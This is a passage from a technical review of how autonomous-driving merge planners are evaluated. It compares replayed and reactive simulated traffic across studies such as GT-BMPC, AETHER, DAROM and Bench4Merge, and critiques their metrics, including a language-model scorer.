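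## The same scenes with replayed and with reacting traffic

In a dense merge, the hardest thing to predict is whether the follower will make room. Log replay removes this uncertainty because the follower's movements are fixed in advance. Running every scene twice, once with the recorded movements and once with cars that respond, gives some idea of how much this matters. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, tested their own merging planner and five others this way on 100 on-ramp scenes from the INTERACTION dataset.

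### Yield or assert

The planner finds the nearest mainline car and compares merging ahead of it, merging behind it and staying in the current lane. It can also probe by driving between the two lanes for a while to see how others respond. For each plan, it assumes that only one mainline driver will interact with the ego vehicle, either yielding or asserting the right of way. It then simulates every combination of plan and reaction five seconds ahead.

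The simulated mainline cars follow IDM, with an added rule for when a car on the ramp starts to count as the vehicle ahead. The follower treats the merging car as if it were already in the mainline lane, but at a distance of

d = |Δx| · β^(2·|Δy| / w)

where Δx is the distance along the road, Δy the distance sideways, w the lane width and β the follower's reluctance to yield. Take a merging car 10 m ahead. With β = 1.5, it counts as 22.5 m away while it is in the middle of its own lane, 15 m away when it is on the line, and 10 m away once it has moved over. With β = 3, the distances are 90, 30 and 10 m, so the follower hardly reacts until the merging car is well across.

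The planner gives every simulated future one penalty score for the ego vehicle and one for the mainline cars together, covering safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the target lane. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium between the two sides. If there are several, it takes the one with the lowest total penalty. If there are none, it assumes the mainline driver commits first and the ego vehicle responds.

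The ego vehicle can't observe the other driver's real costs, so it uses a Bayesian filter, as the highD planners do, to estimate the probability that the driver is yielding. It then multiplies the cost of each reaction by one minus that reaction's probability and predicts the reaction with the lower result. Suppose the cost to the mainline cars is 10 for yielding and 6 for asserting. At even odds, the adjusted costs are 5 and 3, so the planner predicts that the driver will assert. Once the probability of yielding rises above 62.5%, it predicts that the driver will yield. At 70%, for example, the adjusted costs are 3 for yielding and 4.2 for asserting.

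A second stage turns the chosen plan into steering and acceleration. It plans a separate trajectory for each likely reaction by the other driver, but all share the same first step. The car drives only that step, and the stage plans again a tenth of a second later. This discourages the car from taking a step that is safe only if the other driver yields.

### Results in both kinds of traffic

Zhang and colleagues call their planner GT-BMPC. NE-MPC is their earlier version, which plans a single trajectory. SE-MPC assumes that one side commits first, and Y-MPC assumes that mainline drivers always yield. PGame uses a potential game, and iLQGame calculates equilibrium trajectories for all cars at once. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the result with replayed cars and the second is the result with IDM cars.

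| Planner | Collisions in 100 scenes | Distance left to target lane | Jerk, root mean square | Peak jerk | ADE, replay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-BMPC | 0 / 0 | 1.21 / 1.09 m | 0.21 / 0.24 m/s³ | 0.52 / 0.60 m/s³ | 0.71 m |
| NE-MPC | 0 / 0 | 1.20 / 1.07 m | 0.21 / 0.24 m/s³ | 0.52 / 0.60 m/s³ | 0.70 m |
| SE-MPC | 1 / 0 | 1.13 / 0.97 m | 0.21 / 0.24 m/s³ | 0.49 / 0.57 m/s³ | 0.72 m |
| Y-MPC | 1 / 0 | 1.13 / 0.96 m | 0.20 / 0.24 m/s³ | 0.48 / 0.56 m/s³ | 0.75 m |
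| PGame | 6 / 2 | 0.78 / 0.55 m | 0.42 / 0.39 m/s³ | 5.77 / 4.74 m/s³ | 0.91 m |
| iLQGame | 5 / 1 | 0.92 / 0.60 m | 1.45 / 1.12 m/s³ | 2.97 / 2.98 m/s³ | 1.19 m |

Across the six planners, collisions fall from 13 to 3 when the other cars react. PGame and iLQGame account for most of the drop. The other four had at most one collision in 100 scenes, and a planner with none could still have a true collision rate of about 3%.

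The paper calls the distance in the third column "lateral progress", although a smaller value means more progress. The planners that collided most had moved over furthest, and the two with no collisions had moved over least. Zhang and colleagues attribute GT-BMPC's slower progress to its probing. They don't report how many merges any planner completed, so part of GT-BMPC's safety may come from waiting.

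Y-MPC's result with IDM cars reflects the traffic more than the planner. Y-MPC assumes that everyone yields, which is dangerous on a real ramp, but it had no collisions because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the simulated drivers were cooperative. GT-BMPC has a similar advantage because it predicts other drivers with a version of IDM.

The first four planners differ little in comfort. GT-BMPC turns slightly more smoothly than NE-MPC, with a root-mean-square heading acceleration of 0.12 against 0.14 rad/s² in replay and 0.15 against 0.17 rad/s² among IDM cars. PGame's two jerk figures can't both be right if they cover the same 40 steps per scene, because peaks averaging 5.77 m/s³ would alone produce a root mean square of at least 0.9 m/s³.

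Zhang and colleagues use the lowest time-to-collision in each scene, to either the leader or the follower, and take sideways movement into account. They plot the distribution for replayed traffic, where the mean and lower quartile are both higher for GT-BMPC than for NE-MPC.

Exact values are given for one scene, in which a mainline car slows down for a second and then speeds up again. GT-BMPC, NE-MPC and Y-MPC all start to move over. Y-MPC detects the danger too late and collides. The other two return to their lane, with minimum times-to-collision of 4.10 seconds for GT-BMPC and 2.50 seconds for NE-MPC. Both of these runs count as collision-free, although neither completes the merge.

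### Four seconds of a merge

Each scene lasts four seconds, while the planner looks five seconds ahead. Four seconds is long enough to show whether the planner cuts in front of a driver who isn't yielding and whether it can abandon an attempt in time, but too short to show whether it finds another gap before the lane ends if it drops back. At the end of a replayed scene, GT-BMPC is on average 1.21 m from the target lane, presumably measured to the lane's centre. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m wide, about 0.4 m of the car would still be outside the lane. If the follower is closing in at that moment, the scene may end before the two cars collide.

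Short scenes also limit how much replay can distort the result. If a planner's vehicle accelerates 0.3 m/s² less than the recorded driver did, it is 2.4 m behind the recorded position after four seconds and almost 22 m behind after twelve, so the replayed follower is much more likely to hit it in the longer scene.

*BARK* (2020), a benchmark for driving behaviour, reports worse results with replayed INTERACTION traffic. It placed cars controlled by IDM and two other methods among the recorded ones, and without tuning, most of the controlled cars could not drive alongside the replayed ones. The paper attributes this to the rule-based methods not anticipating what others will do, but the replayed cars couldn't adapt either.

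### ADE when another gap is also safe

Zhang and colleagues interpret the low ADE of GT-BMPC, NE-MPC and SE-MPC as a sign of more human-like driving, but a low ADE is easy to get over four seconds. A car that starts at the recorded driver's position and speed and accelerates 0.3 m/s² less than that driver has an ADE of 0.8 m, even if it ignores the traffic. The differences of a few centimetres between the first four planners are too small to mean much. Y-MPC's ADE is only 4 cm higher than GT-BMPC's, even though Y-MPC makes an unsafe assumption about other drivers.

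ADE also penalises a good merge into a different gap. Suppose mainline cars are 10 m apart and the planner drops back by one gap, braking steadily over the four seconds. It ends up 10 m behind the recorded driver, with an ADE of 3.3 m. If this happened in one scene out of ten and its ADE was 0.42 m in the others, the average would be 0.71 m, the same as GT-BMPC's. The average therefore doesn't show whether the planner chose the same gaps as the recorded drivers.

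In replay, ADE and the collision rate aren't independent either, because staying near the recorded path lowers both. The same planners can look both human-like and safe for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues sensibly give no ADE for reactive traffic.

Training results from *Apollo World* (2026), a driving simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, also show that a lower ADE doesn't always mean better driving. In its last training stage, the simulated traffic learned to avoid collisions. The collision rate fell from 1.51% to 0.60%, while ADE over four seconds rose from 0.74 to 0.78 m.

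It would be fairer to report how often the planner chose the recorded driver's gap, and to calculate ADE only for those merges. Even then, ADE would measure how closely the planner matched one driver, who may have merged badly.

### 190 collision-free plans out of 200

An earlier planner also estimates whether the follower will yield, but it makes a yes-or-no decision. Jinning Li, Liting Sun and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*. It uses a classifier trained on recorded merges, which takes the cars' positions and speeds as input. If the classifier's score is above 0.85, the planner predicts that the follower will treat the ego vehicle as the vehicle ahead. Otherwise, it predicts that the follower will keep following the leader. The planner then searches ten seconds ahead for the best combination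 of acceleration and sideways speed.

To predict how the follower accelerates, they fitted two driver models to 115 recorded merges in which the merging car got in ahead of the follower and 75 in which it had to go behind. In the IDM fits to the successful merges, the average time headway was 0.52 seconds, about a third of the typical 1.6 seconds. A simulated follower with standard IDM settings would therefore leave much more room than these drivers did. The fits are rough, though. For the unsuccessful merges, the average value for comfortable braking was 62 m/s², more than six times the acceleration of gravity.

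The other model, the velocity difference model, predicted acceleration better. It sets a preferred speed for each distance to the vehicle ahead and also responds to how much faster or slower that vehicle is moving. In simulation, the planner succeeded in 497 of 500 merges when it used this model, and in 437 when it used IDM with values from earlier literature. This comparison favored the velocity difference model because the simulated traffic also followed it, with settings drawn from the same fits.

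On 200 recorded merges from INTERACTION, the planner with the fitted model succeeded 190 times. Jinning Li and colleagues define success as a trajectory that doesn't overlap with another car's at any time step. The ego vehicle doesn't have to reach the mainline, so staying in its own lane without a collision would also count. The planner's reward encourages lane changes, but it penalizes a collision as much as 100 steps in the wrong lane. The 95% is therefore a collision-free rate, and an unknown number of the 190 runs may have ended without a merge.

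The paper attributes the lower rate on recorded traffic to real drivers being harder to predict, and the prediction errors were larger there. But the scenes use the recorded trajectories of the leader and follower, which apparently didn't respond to the ego vehicle, so replay may have caused some of the ten failures. The paper also concludes that the fitted model outperformed the one with fixed settings, but it shows this only in simulation, because only the fitted model was run on the recorded traffic.

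### How much replay distorts general driving

Larger comparisons of replayed and reactive traffic cover general driving rather than merging alone. Bergamini and colleagues tested an imitation-trained planner on recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Their system, SimNet, moves the other cars using a neural network trained on about 1,000 hours of driving.

| Errors by the planner | Log replay | SimNet |
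|---|---|---|
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Passive behaviour | 32 | 124 |

Nearly all the rear collisions disappear in SimNet, but not all of them were false alarms. In some, the ego vehicle was only slightly slower than the recorded car and the follower did not adjust. In others, the ego vehicle stayed stopped at a green light, which is a real fault even if a human follower would have stopped. SimNet records this fault as passive behaviour.

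This reclassification can't explain the whole increase in passive behaviour. There are 92 more passive cases but only 58 fewer rear collisions, so at least 34 must have another cause. One such cause is the planner's tendency to wait for neighbouring cars to move first. SimNet's cars also tend to wait, since they too learned by imitation. Some of the 124 passive cases may therefore be standoffs in which each car waits for the other, caused as much by the traffic model as by the planner.

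Siying Li and colleagues built AETHER, a test system that reconstructs recorded scenes in enough detail to produce camera images and lidar data for the planner. They tested four planners on 55 scenes, with up to three runs per planner in each scene. This gave 656 pairs of episodes of up to 12 seconds, and each pair had one episode with replayed traffic and one with reactive traffic. With replayed traffic, between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner.

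| Planner | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 | 1 | 28 | 32 |
| UniAD | 52 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| GaussianFusion | 58 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| VAD | 35 | 0 | 35 | 46 |
| All | 195 | 9 | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions for which the ego vehicle wasn't at fault were rear-end collisions under replay. Hard braking rarely caused them. The ego vehicle had braked at more than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases. Usually it was hit because it had fallen behind its recorded position. In two of every three runs, it started with a random speed error of up to 1 m/s, which by itself could put it 12 m behind by the end of the run.

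At-fault collisions rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reacting traffic, but the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero. The abstract nevertheless states that replay under-counts collisions caused by the ego vehicle. The rise could also come from the extra cars that the reactive version adds when fewer than five cars are moving nearby.

Replay greatly exaggerated how often these planners crashed, but their ranking was the same in both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate. If the same holds for merging, comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the success rates themselves.

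The type of reactive traffic can change a ranking, however. On the harder of two test sets in *nuPlan-R*, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 75.19 and the learned Diffusion-Planner 68.83 when the other cars follow IDM. When a learned model drives those cars, PDM-Closed scores 67.33 and Diffusion-Planner 75.70. The learned traffic model may favor Diffusion-Planner because both use diffusion, a method for generating data from random noise.

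### Who is at fault when the follower hits the merging car

Siying Li and colleagues count a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless that vehicle is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. This rule is reasonable for a car that stays in its lane, but in a merge it would excuse the most obvious mistake, pulling out directly in front of a faster car.

Suppose the ego vehicle enters at 20 m/s, 4 m in front of a follower travelling at 25 m/s. If neither changes speed, the follower hits it after 0.8 seconds. To avoid that, the follower needs a distance of at least

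Δv·t + Δv² / (2b)

where Δv is the speed difference, t the follower's reaction time and b its braking. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 3 m/s², this comes to 9.2 m. The follower had only 4 m, so the ego vehicle caused the collision, but under AETHER's rule it would not be at fault. A merge test could use this distance to decide instead: if the ego vehicle left less room than the follower needed, the collision is its fault.

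AETHER's reactive cars would also respond late to a merge. They follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks the path, then brake according to IDM. Another car counts as blocking the path if its centre is within 0.4 m plus half the two cars' combined width of it. For cars 1.8 m wide in lanes 3.5 m wide, the ego vehicle would be about 0.45 m over the line before the follower reacted. The reactive cars also can't change lanes to make room. Siying Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether this traffic behaves like real drivers.

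### Learned traffic that fails to yield

A traffic model trained on recordings can also fail, although it might be expected to respond earlier. *ReactSim-Bench* tests such models by making the ego vehicle depart from the recording and measuring whether the simulated drivers cope. In one example, the ego vehicle leaves the ramp earlier than the recorded car did, and the car behind has to yield. With the model CATK, that car slows down too little and hits the ego vehicle. With CTG, it stays close to its recorded path and also hits the ego vehicle. The car brakes in time only with TrajTok.

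In a merge test, the first two collisions could count against the policy, even though people had checked that a reasonable driver could avoid the conflicts. Much as in log replay, these models may keep following the recorded movement after the situation has changed, because they learned to reproduce recordings.

The benchmark has 2,636 such scenarios, chosen to be difficult, and log replay leads to a collision with the ego vehicle in 83% of them. Even with CATK, the best of the six learned models, the simulated driver was at fault in an average of 0.14 collisions per scenario, or about one every seven scenarios. When CATK also controlled the ego vehicle, the average fell to 0.0095 because the model could coordinate both cars. A model can therefore produce realistic traffic on its own and still respond badly to a policy it doesn't control.

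A low collision rate doesn't prove that simulated drivers are realistic, since they may yield more readily than real drivers. In *Apollo World*, 92.32% of ordinary scenes passed without a collision under replay and 98.94% with reactive cars. But the reactive cars' aggressiveness is adjustable, and in a set of dense interactions they collided with the ego vehicle in 2.1% of cases at the most conservative setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. The right setting for a merge test depends on how often real following drivers make room, which is why researchers have also built traffic models specifically for merging, as in *Bench4Merge* (2024).

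## Traffic models fitted to recordings: DAROM and Bench4Merge

Researchers can fit a traffic model to a recording loosely or closely. In a loose fit, they take only a few numbers from the recording, such as how many cars pass per hour, and use formulas to control the cars. In a close fit, they train a neural network on hundreds of thousands of recorded moments and use it to control every mainline car. In both cases, none of the cars the ego vehicle encounters was driven by a person.

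### Traffic counts from NGSIM

In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency*, Tabrizian, Huang and colleagues (2026) took only a few numbers from recorded traffic. Their policy, DAROM, drives a car that has no sensors for other vehicles. A roadside unit sends it their positions, which can be up to two seconds old. The two-second delay is a deliberate stress test, since the usual delay is about a tenth of a second. The policy's network has to infer the present situation from the old observation, its age and a record of the car's actions since then.

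The traffic runs in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Tabrizian and colleagues took the number of cars per hour in each lane and the cars' desired top speeds from the US-101 part of NGSIM. SUMO's formulas determine the rest of the cars' behavior. Aggressive drivers keep a time headway of 0.1 to 0.7 seconds and cooperative ones 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. Tabrizian and colleagues don't derive these ranges from the recording.

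The table compares two versions of DAROM. The simple network treats the record of past actions as one long list, while the recurrent network processes it in order.

| Traffic | Cars per hour in each lane | Simple network: success | Collisions | No-merges | Recurrent network: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 360 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 684–720 | 69.6% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 99.9% |
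| Hard | 1,374–1,490 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

The simple network fails to merge almost a third of the time in medium traffic, although it would look safe at every traffic level if judged only by collisions. In hard traffic, its three outcomes add up to zero and its average speed is close to zero, so the car apparently stood still and the evaluation never counted this as a no-merge. The recurrent network's results show that the merges were possible.

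The paper once confuses failures to merge with collisions. In hard traffic, a version without the network stage for delays had a no-merge rate of 2.46% and a collision rate of 0.13%. The text reports the 2.46% as the collision rate and concludes that this version can't reliably avoid accidents.

The tests contain no recorded vehicles and no merges made by people, so it would be misleading to list these figures as NGSIM results, although the abstract describes the experiments as "using real-world traffic data" from NGSIM. SUMO and the researchers' headway ranges determine whether a follower makes room. The traffic counts may not be the recorded ones either at two of the three levels. The hard level's uneven counts look like measurements, but the easy level has exactly 360 cars per hour in every lane. At 10 m/s, that is one car every 100 m, compared with one every 22 to 33 m in NGSIM.

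Tabrizian and colleagues mention passive actor-critic's 92% in their introduction. That result and DAROM's 99.8% both use NGSIM, but they aren't directly comparable because passive actor-critic drove among replayed cars and DAROM drove among simulated ones. Tracking errors and collisions with cars that can't brake don't affect DAROM's result, but it depends on how willing the simulated drivers are to yield, which nobody compared with the recording.

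They are more precise in their conclusion than in the abstract, describing simulations with parameters derived from NGSIM and warning that results may differ on a real road. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call such tests "dataset-calibrated simulations", which is a good general label, though their own policy is for mixed traffic in general.

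### Mainline drivers learned from traffic jams

*Bench4Merge* takes far more from recordings. In the April 2025 version, every test begins with one of more than 50,000 scenes extracted from AD4CHE, the recording of congested Chinese motorways. The scene sets the starting positions and speeds of the mainline cars, and a neural network drives them from then on.

The researchers grouped the scenes by average speed and average distance between cars. They used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters and assigns each scene to its most probable cluster. The three resulting classes are called highly dense, medium dense and lower dense, but all three are traffic jams. The plotted scenes have average distances of 2 to 6 m between cars and average speeds of up to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h), with slower traffic where the cars are closer together.

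Each mainline vehicle also has one of three style labels. Vehicles over 6 m long are "long". A shorter vehicle is "friendly" if somebody cut in front of it during the recording and "offensive" if nobody did. The rule is too weak to justify these names, because a driver also counts as offensive if nobody tried to cut in.

The researchers trained the network on five-second samples cut from recordings. They kept only cars that moved at 1 to 5 m/s within 10 m of the car ahead and had other cars close by in the next lane. AD4CHE supplied 270,000 samples, and nuPlan, exiD and a test vehicle from the ride-hailing company DiDi supplied 100,000 each. The exiD number is surprisingly high for such light traffic, though overlapping samples may partly explain it.

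In each sample, the network receives the first second and has to predict the other four. During a test, it goes through these steps for every mainline car ten times a second:

1. It takes the last second of movement of that car and the vehicles around it, the course of the mainline and merging lanes, and the car's style label. All positions are relative to that car.
2. It turns each vehicle's data into a list of numbers and mixes into it the lists of the other vehicles. The network calculates how much each of them should count, so a car pushing in from the ramp can count for more than one further ahead. This is called self-attention.
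3. It adds information about the two lanes in the same way.
4. It outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds, which the simulator follows until the next update.

Unlike an IDM driver, a car driven this way can respond to a merging vehicle before that vehicle enters its lane, and can move sideways within the lane. In the recordings, offensive drivers were on average 29 cm from the centre of their lane and friendly ones 13 cm. Drivers may therefore defend a gap partly through their lateral position, which IDM can't reproduce because it only sets acceleration.

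The style labels help because a network trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and what the driver did is known to average different behaviours together. If half the drivers in some situation slow to 2 m/s and the other half speed up to 4 m/s, the best single prediction is 3 m/s, a speed none of them chose. With labels, the network can learn one response for friendly drivers and another for offensive ones.

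But the label comes from the whole recording, including what happened after the moment the network has to predict. "Friendly" means that another car merged ahead of this one at some point. The network may have learned that friendly cars eventually let someone in and offensive ones never do, however the merging car behaves. The label would then decide the outcome of some negotiations in the simulator before they start. The paper doesn't report success separately for each kind of follower, which would have tested this, and it doesn't give the mix of labels in its tests.

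### One policy in two kinds of traffic

To show that the learned traffic makes a difference, the researchers ran the same reinforcement-learning merging policy among IDM cars and among their own learned cars. A language model assigned the score in the last column.

| Traffic | Success rate | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IDM cars | 85% | 5.96 |
| Learned, highly dense | 55% | 4.99 |
| Learned, medium dense | 35% | 3.48 |
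| Learned, lower dense | 50% | 4.42 |

The paper concludes that rule-based traffic is too simple because it lacks the fine-grained behaviour of real drivers. The drop is large, but realism is only one possible reason for it.

The policy's performance may also have dropped because the traffic was unfamiliar. The paper doesn't state which traffic the policy was trained in. If it was trained among IDM cars, it learned how they respond and might do worse among any other drivers, realistic or not. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a second policy in the learned traffic and test it in both kinds of traffic. If that policy did badly among IDM cars, unfamiliarity would explain much of the first policy's drop.

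The starting scenes may also differ. The paper describes earlier IDM simulators as placing cars along the lane by rule, and it doesn't specify whether its own IDM test started from the AD4CHE scenes. If the test didn't, the 85% may be partly due to larger gaps.

The paper also doesn't define success or count collisions separately from failures to merge. Some collisions could be the follower's fault, as when the learned traffic models in *ReactSim-Bench* failed to yield.

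Success is lowest in the middle density class and slightly higher in the densest traffic than in the lightest. This may be because the densest traffic is also the slowest, so gaps between cars change little while the ego vehicle manoeuvres. The researchers take the different success rates as support for their three classes, but the classes don't rank scenes by difficulty.

Chance could also have produced this pattern. All four success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would have to be if the policy attempted 20 merges in each kind of traffic. With 100 merges in each, that would be a coincidence. With 20, the policy would have succeeded 11, 7 and 10 times in the three classes, and differences that small are weak evidence that the classes differ. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for the drop from IDM traffic, where the policy would have succeeded in 17 of 20 merges, compared with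 28 of 60 across the three classes.

### Similar spacing, much rougher driving

The most direct evidence on realism is a comparison between simulated and recorded mainline cars over 100 runs.

| | Offensive: recorded / simulated | Friendly: recorded / simulated | Long: recorded / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 4.07 / 3.82 m | 5.35 / 5.81 m | 6.49 / 7.73 m |
| Speed | 2.96 / 2.40 m/s | 2.95 / 2.15 m/s | 2.03 / 1.62 m/s |
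| Average acceleration | 0.17 / −0.11 m/s² | 0.19 / −0.08 m/s² | 0.15 / −0.26 m/s² |
| Standard deviation of acceleration | 0.31 / 1.91 m/s² | 0.41 / 1.56 m/s² | 0.09 / 1.43 m/s² |
| Offset from lane centre | −0.29 / −0.23 m | −0.13 / −0.14 m | 0.04 / 0.02 m |

The researchers cite the distances, which match the recorded ones well for the two short types. The offsets match too, and the three styles differ from one another in roughly the right way. But the simulated cars are 19% to 27% slower than the recorded ones, and on average they slow down where the real drivers sped up.

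Accelerations vary more in the simulation than in the recording, by a factor of about four for friendly vehicles, six for offensive ones and sixteen for long ones. A car travelling at 2.4 m/s that brakes at 1.9 m/s² stops in about 1.3 seconds, so if these figures describe real changes of speed, the simulated traffic speeds up and slows down abruptly.

They may instead reflect a tremor too small to see. At ten frames per second, displacing a car by one centimetre in a single frame produces a false acceleration of up to 2 m/s², just as a tracking error does in a recording. The network makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so slight disagreements between successive plans would be enough to cause this. Training may also contribute. The simulator uses only the beginning of each plan, and the paper describes a weighting that decays with time, which would make the network most accurate about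 the immediate future. However, the formula as printed gives later moments more weight.

A centimetre of jitter in a car's position wouldn't change which car gets into a gap, but it could affect a policy that observes its neighbours' speeds, or one that follows the car ahead closely and copies its jerky movements.

More importantly, the comparison covers how mainline cars drive on average, not how they respond to a car on the ramp. A convincing test would start the simulator a few seconds before each recorded merge, move the merging car as the person drove it, and count how often the simulated follower yields when the real one did. Without such a test, we don't know whether the learned traffic yields more or less often than Chinese drivers do.

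### Whether human-like traffic trains better policies

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, give two reasons to be careful about such comparisons. They studied whether a driving policy learns better when it trains among driver models that resemble people. Their simulations covered ordinary lane driving on a three-lane motorway, not merging.

Jiang and colleagues built eight driver models. Three combine a rule for lane changes with a formula for acceleration, either IDM or one of two older formulas, Gipps and Krauß. Three are neural networks that imitate recorded drivers. The last two accelerate and steer at random. They fitted the formulas and trained the networks on 40 of the 60 highD recordings, then let each model drive all the cars on the road.

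The first number in the table measures how far a model's speeds, accelerations, distances and relative speeds are from those of real drivers. It is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, so zero would be a perfect match.

| Driver model | Difference from real drivers | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |
| Simple network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
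| Network with several possible responses | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Attention network | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Random | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Random, with wider steering | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |

By this measure, the simple network is the most human-like of the eight drivers, although it crashes in most runs. Even the random drivers score better than IDM, which almost never crashes. Matching average speeds and distances is therefore weak evidence that a model drives like a person, and the comparison in *Bench4Merge* is largely of this kind. *Bench4Merge* doesn't report how often the mainline cars hit one another, which would have been an easy check. Its network may well be better than these models, since it trained on much more data and controls cars in much slower traffic.

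Jiang and colleagues then trained a driving policy with each model controlling the other cars. To test the policies, they fitted a second set of the eight models to the remaining 20 recordings and ran every policy against every model. This shows whether the models that score best on the usual measures of similarity to human driving are also good ones to train with. They express the result as regret, which is 0 if the model that scores best on a measure produced the best policy and 1 if it produced the worst.

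No measure worked consistently. The average divergence in the table had a regret of 0 for motorway driving but 1 for a second task, in which a robot takes an object from a person's hand. The regret of another common measure, the Fréchet distance, ranged from 0 to 0.85 on the motorway, depending on how the researchers compressed the trajectories before comparing them.

A regret of 0 for the divergence also means that the simple network, with its 63% crash rate, produced the best traffic for training, as measured by average reward across all eight kinds of traffic. Five of those kinds crash constantly or drive at random, so a policy that has practised avoiding erratic drivers has an advantage in this test. It might be needlessly cautious among real drivers.

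The results for individual pairs help more in judging the drop from 85%. Policies trained among formula-driven cars generally earned less when the imitation networks drove the other cars, while policies trained among the networks mostly kept their performance among formula-driven cars. The learned traffic was therefore harder, not just unfamiliar, which somewhat supports the view that IDM traffic is too easy. But it was harder at least partly because its drivers kept crashing. A lower success rate in learned traffic is therefore not enough to tell whether the traffic is more realistic or its drivers are worse.

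Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers can make a policy more robust, as long as their behaviour has some structure. Policies trained among the random drivers did poorly. Training in the same traffic used for the test did not always help either. When tested among IDM cars, the policy trained with IDM scored lower than five of the others. A traffic model can therefore be useful for training without being realistic. Realism matters more in a model used for testing, because a policy's success rate there is supposed to predict what would happen on a road.

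### A language model as the examiner

*Bench4Merge* also replaces the usual separate measures of safety, speed and comfort with one score from 0 to 10. The language model DeepSeek-R1 assigns this score after each merge, working only from a text that lists the duration, the average speed, the average and maximum jerk, the point where the car merged, and the average and smallest distances to the cars in front and behind. The text also covers the mainline traffic, whether the car was in a hurry or relaxed, and what counts as good.

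The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh comfort against travel time, but the scores become sensitive to wording. In one test, the researchers changed the data of a simulated merge and asked for new scores.

| | Original | Faster merge | Relaxed instead of in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 8.83 s | 7.00 s | 8.83 s |
| Maximum jerk | 2.95 m/s³ | 2.95 m/s³ | 2.95 m/s³ |
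| Overall score | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Score for efficiency only | 6.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| Score for comfort only | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The efficiency score changed as expected with the faster merge. But describing the driver as relaxed raised the overall score by 1.1 points, although the driving was the same. That is about twice the gain from finishing almost two seconds sooner. The comfort score also changed by 0.3 between the first two columns, although the jerk was the same. According to the paper's text, the comfort score fell in relaxed mode, but in its table the score rises from 7.2 to 7.8.

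Two of the inputs cause further problems. The average jerk in this example is 0.01 m/s³. At ten values per second, the single peak of 2.95 would lift the average to 0.03 if the researchers ignored the sign, so they must have let positive and negative values cancel. A signed average is close to zero for almost any merge that starts and ends at a steady speed, however rough the ride in between, so only the maximum is a useful measure of comfort. In the paper's worked example, the prompt describes anything below 2 m/s³ as comfortable, and the language model calls a value of 0.1 smooth.

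The same prompt defines a distance of less than 6 m from any other vehicle as dangerous. If this means bumper to bumper, a car 4.7 m long needs a gap of almost 17 m to keep that distance in front and behind. Friendly drivers in the recording left 5.35 m, so a follower would have to open a gap about three times the usual size for the ego vehicle to avoid the warning.

The researchers checked the scores against ratings from ten human experts, who worked in five pairs. Each pair rated 20 merges. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement on which merges were better. The last column is the square root of the average squared difference.

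| Set of 20 merges | Between the two experts | Language model and experts' average | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The language model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This is a good result, but agreement may have been easier to reach than it seems. The experts received the data in the same format as the language model, along with video. If that included the explanations of what counts as good, the experts and the model were applying the same rules.

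Failed merges would also raise the correlations. The average scores for the four kinds of traffic rise and fall with the success rate, and they roughly fit a score of 6.7 for a success and 1.7 for a failure. Two experts might rate 20 merges, half of them failures, and give failures about 2 points and successes about 7. If each expert's scores varied randomly around those values by about a point, the two experts' scores would still correlate at about 0.86. Agreeing on which merges failed is therefore enough to produce a high correlation, even if the experts don't agree on which successful merges were better. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 rated merges were failures.

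### Five methods and no human driver

The researchers scored five merging methods, each in 100 tests in highly dense traffic. Reinforcement learning had the highest average score, 5.55, and imitation learning the lowest, 3.65. The scores in between, 5.18, 4.67 and 4.30, belong to a hierarchical form of reinforcement learning and two planners that optimise a trajectory. Hierarchical reinforcement learning scored only slightly higher than one of these planners, which it had clearly beaten in earlier work. The researchers attribute the smaller lead to comfort, which earlier comparisons left out.

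The winning method's lead is uncertain. In the comparison with IDM traffic, what appears to be the same method scored 4.99 in the same density class. That is 0.56 away from its score here, a larger difference than its 0.37 lead over the runner-up. If most scores are near 2 or 7, the average of 100 tests has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so neighbouring methods in the ranking could easily swap places. The gap between first and last is too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show how well imitation works in general, because the imitation method comes from a paper about open-loop evaluation of city driving, not merging.

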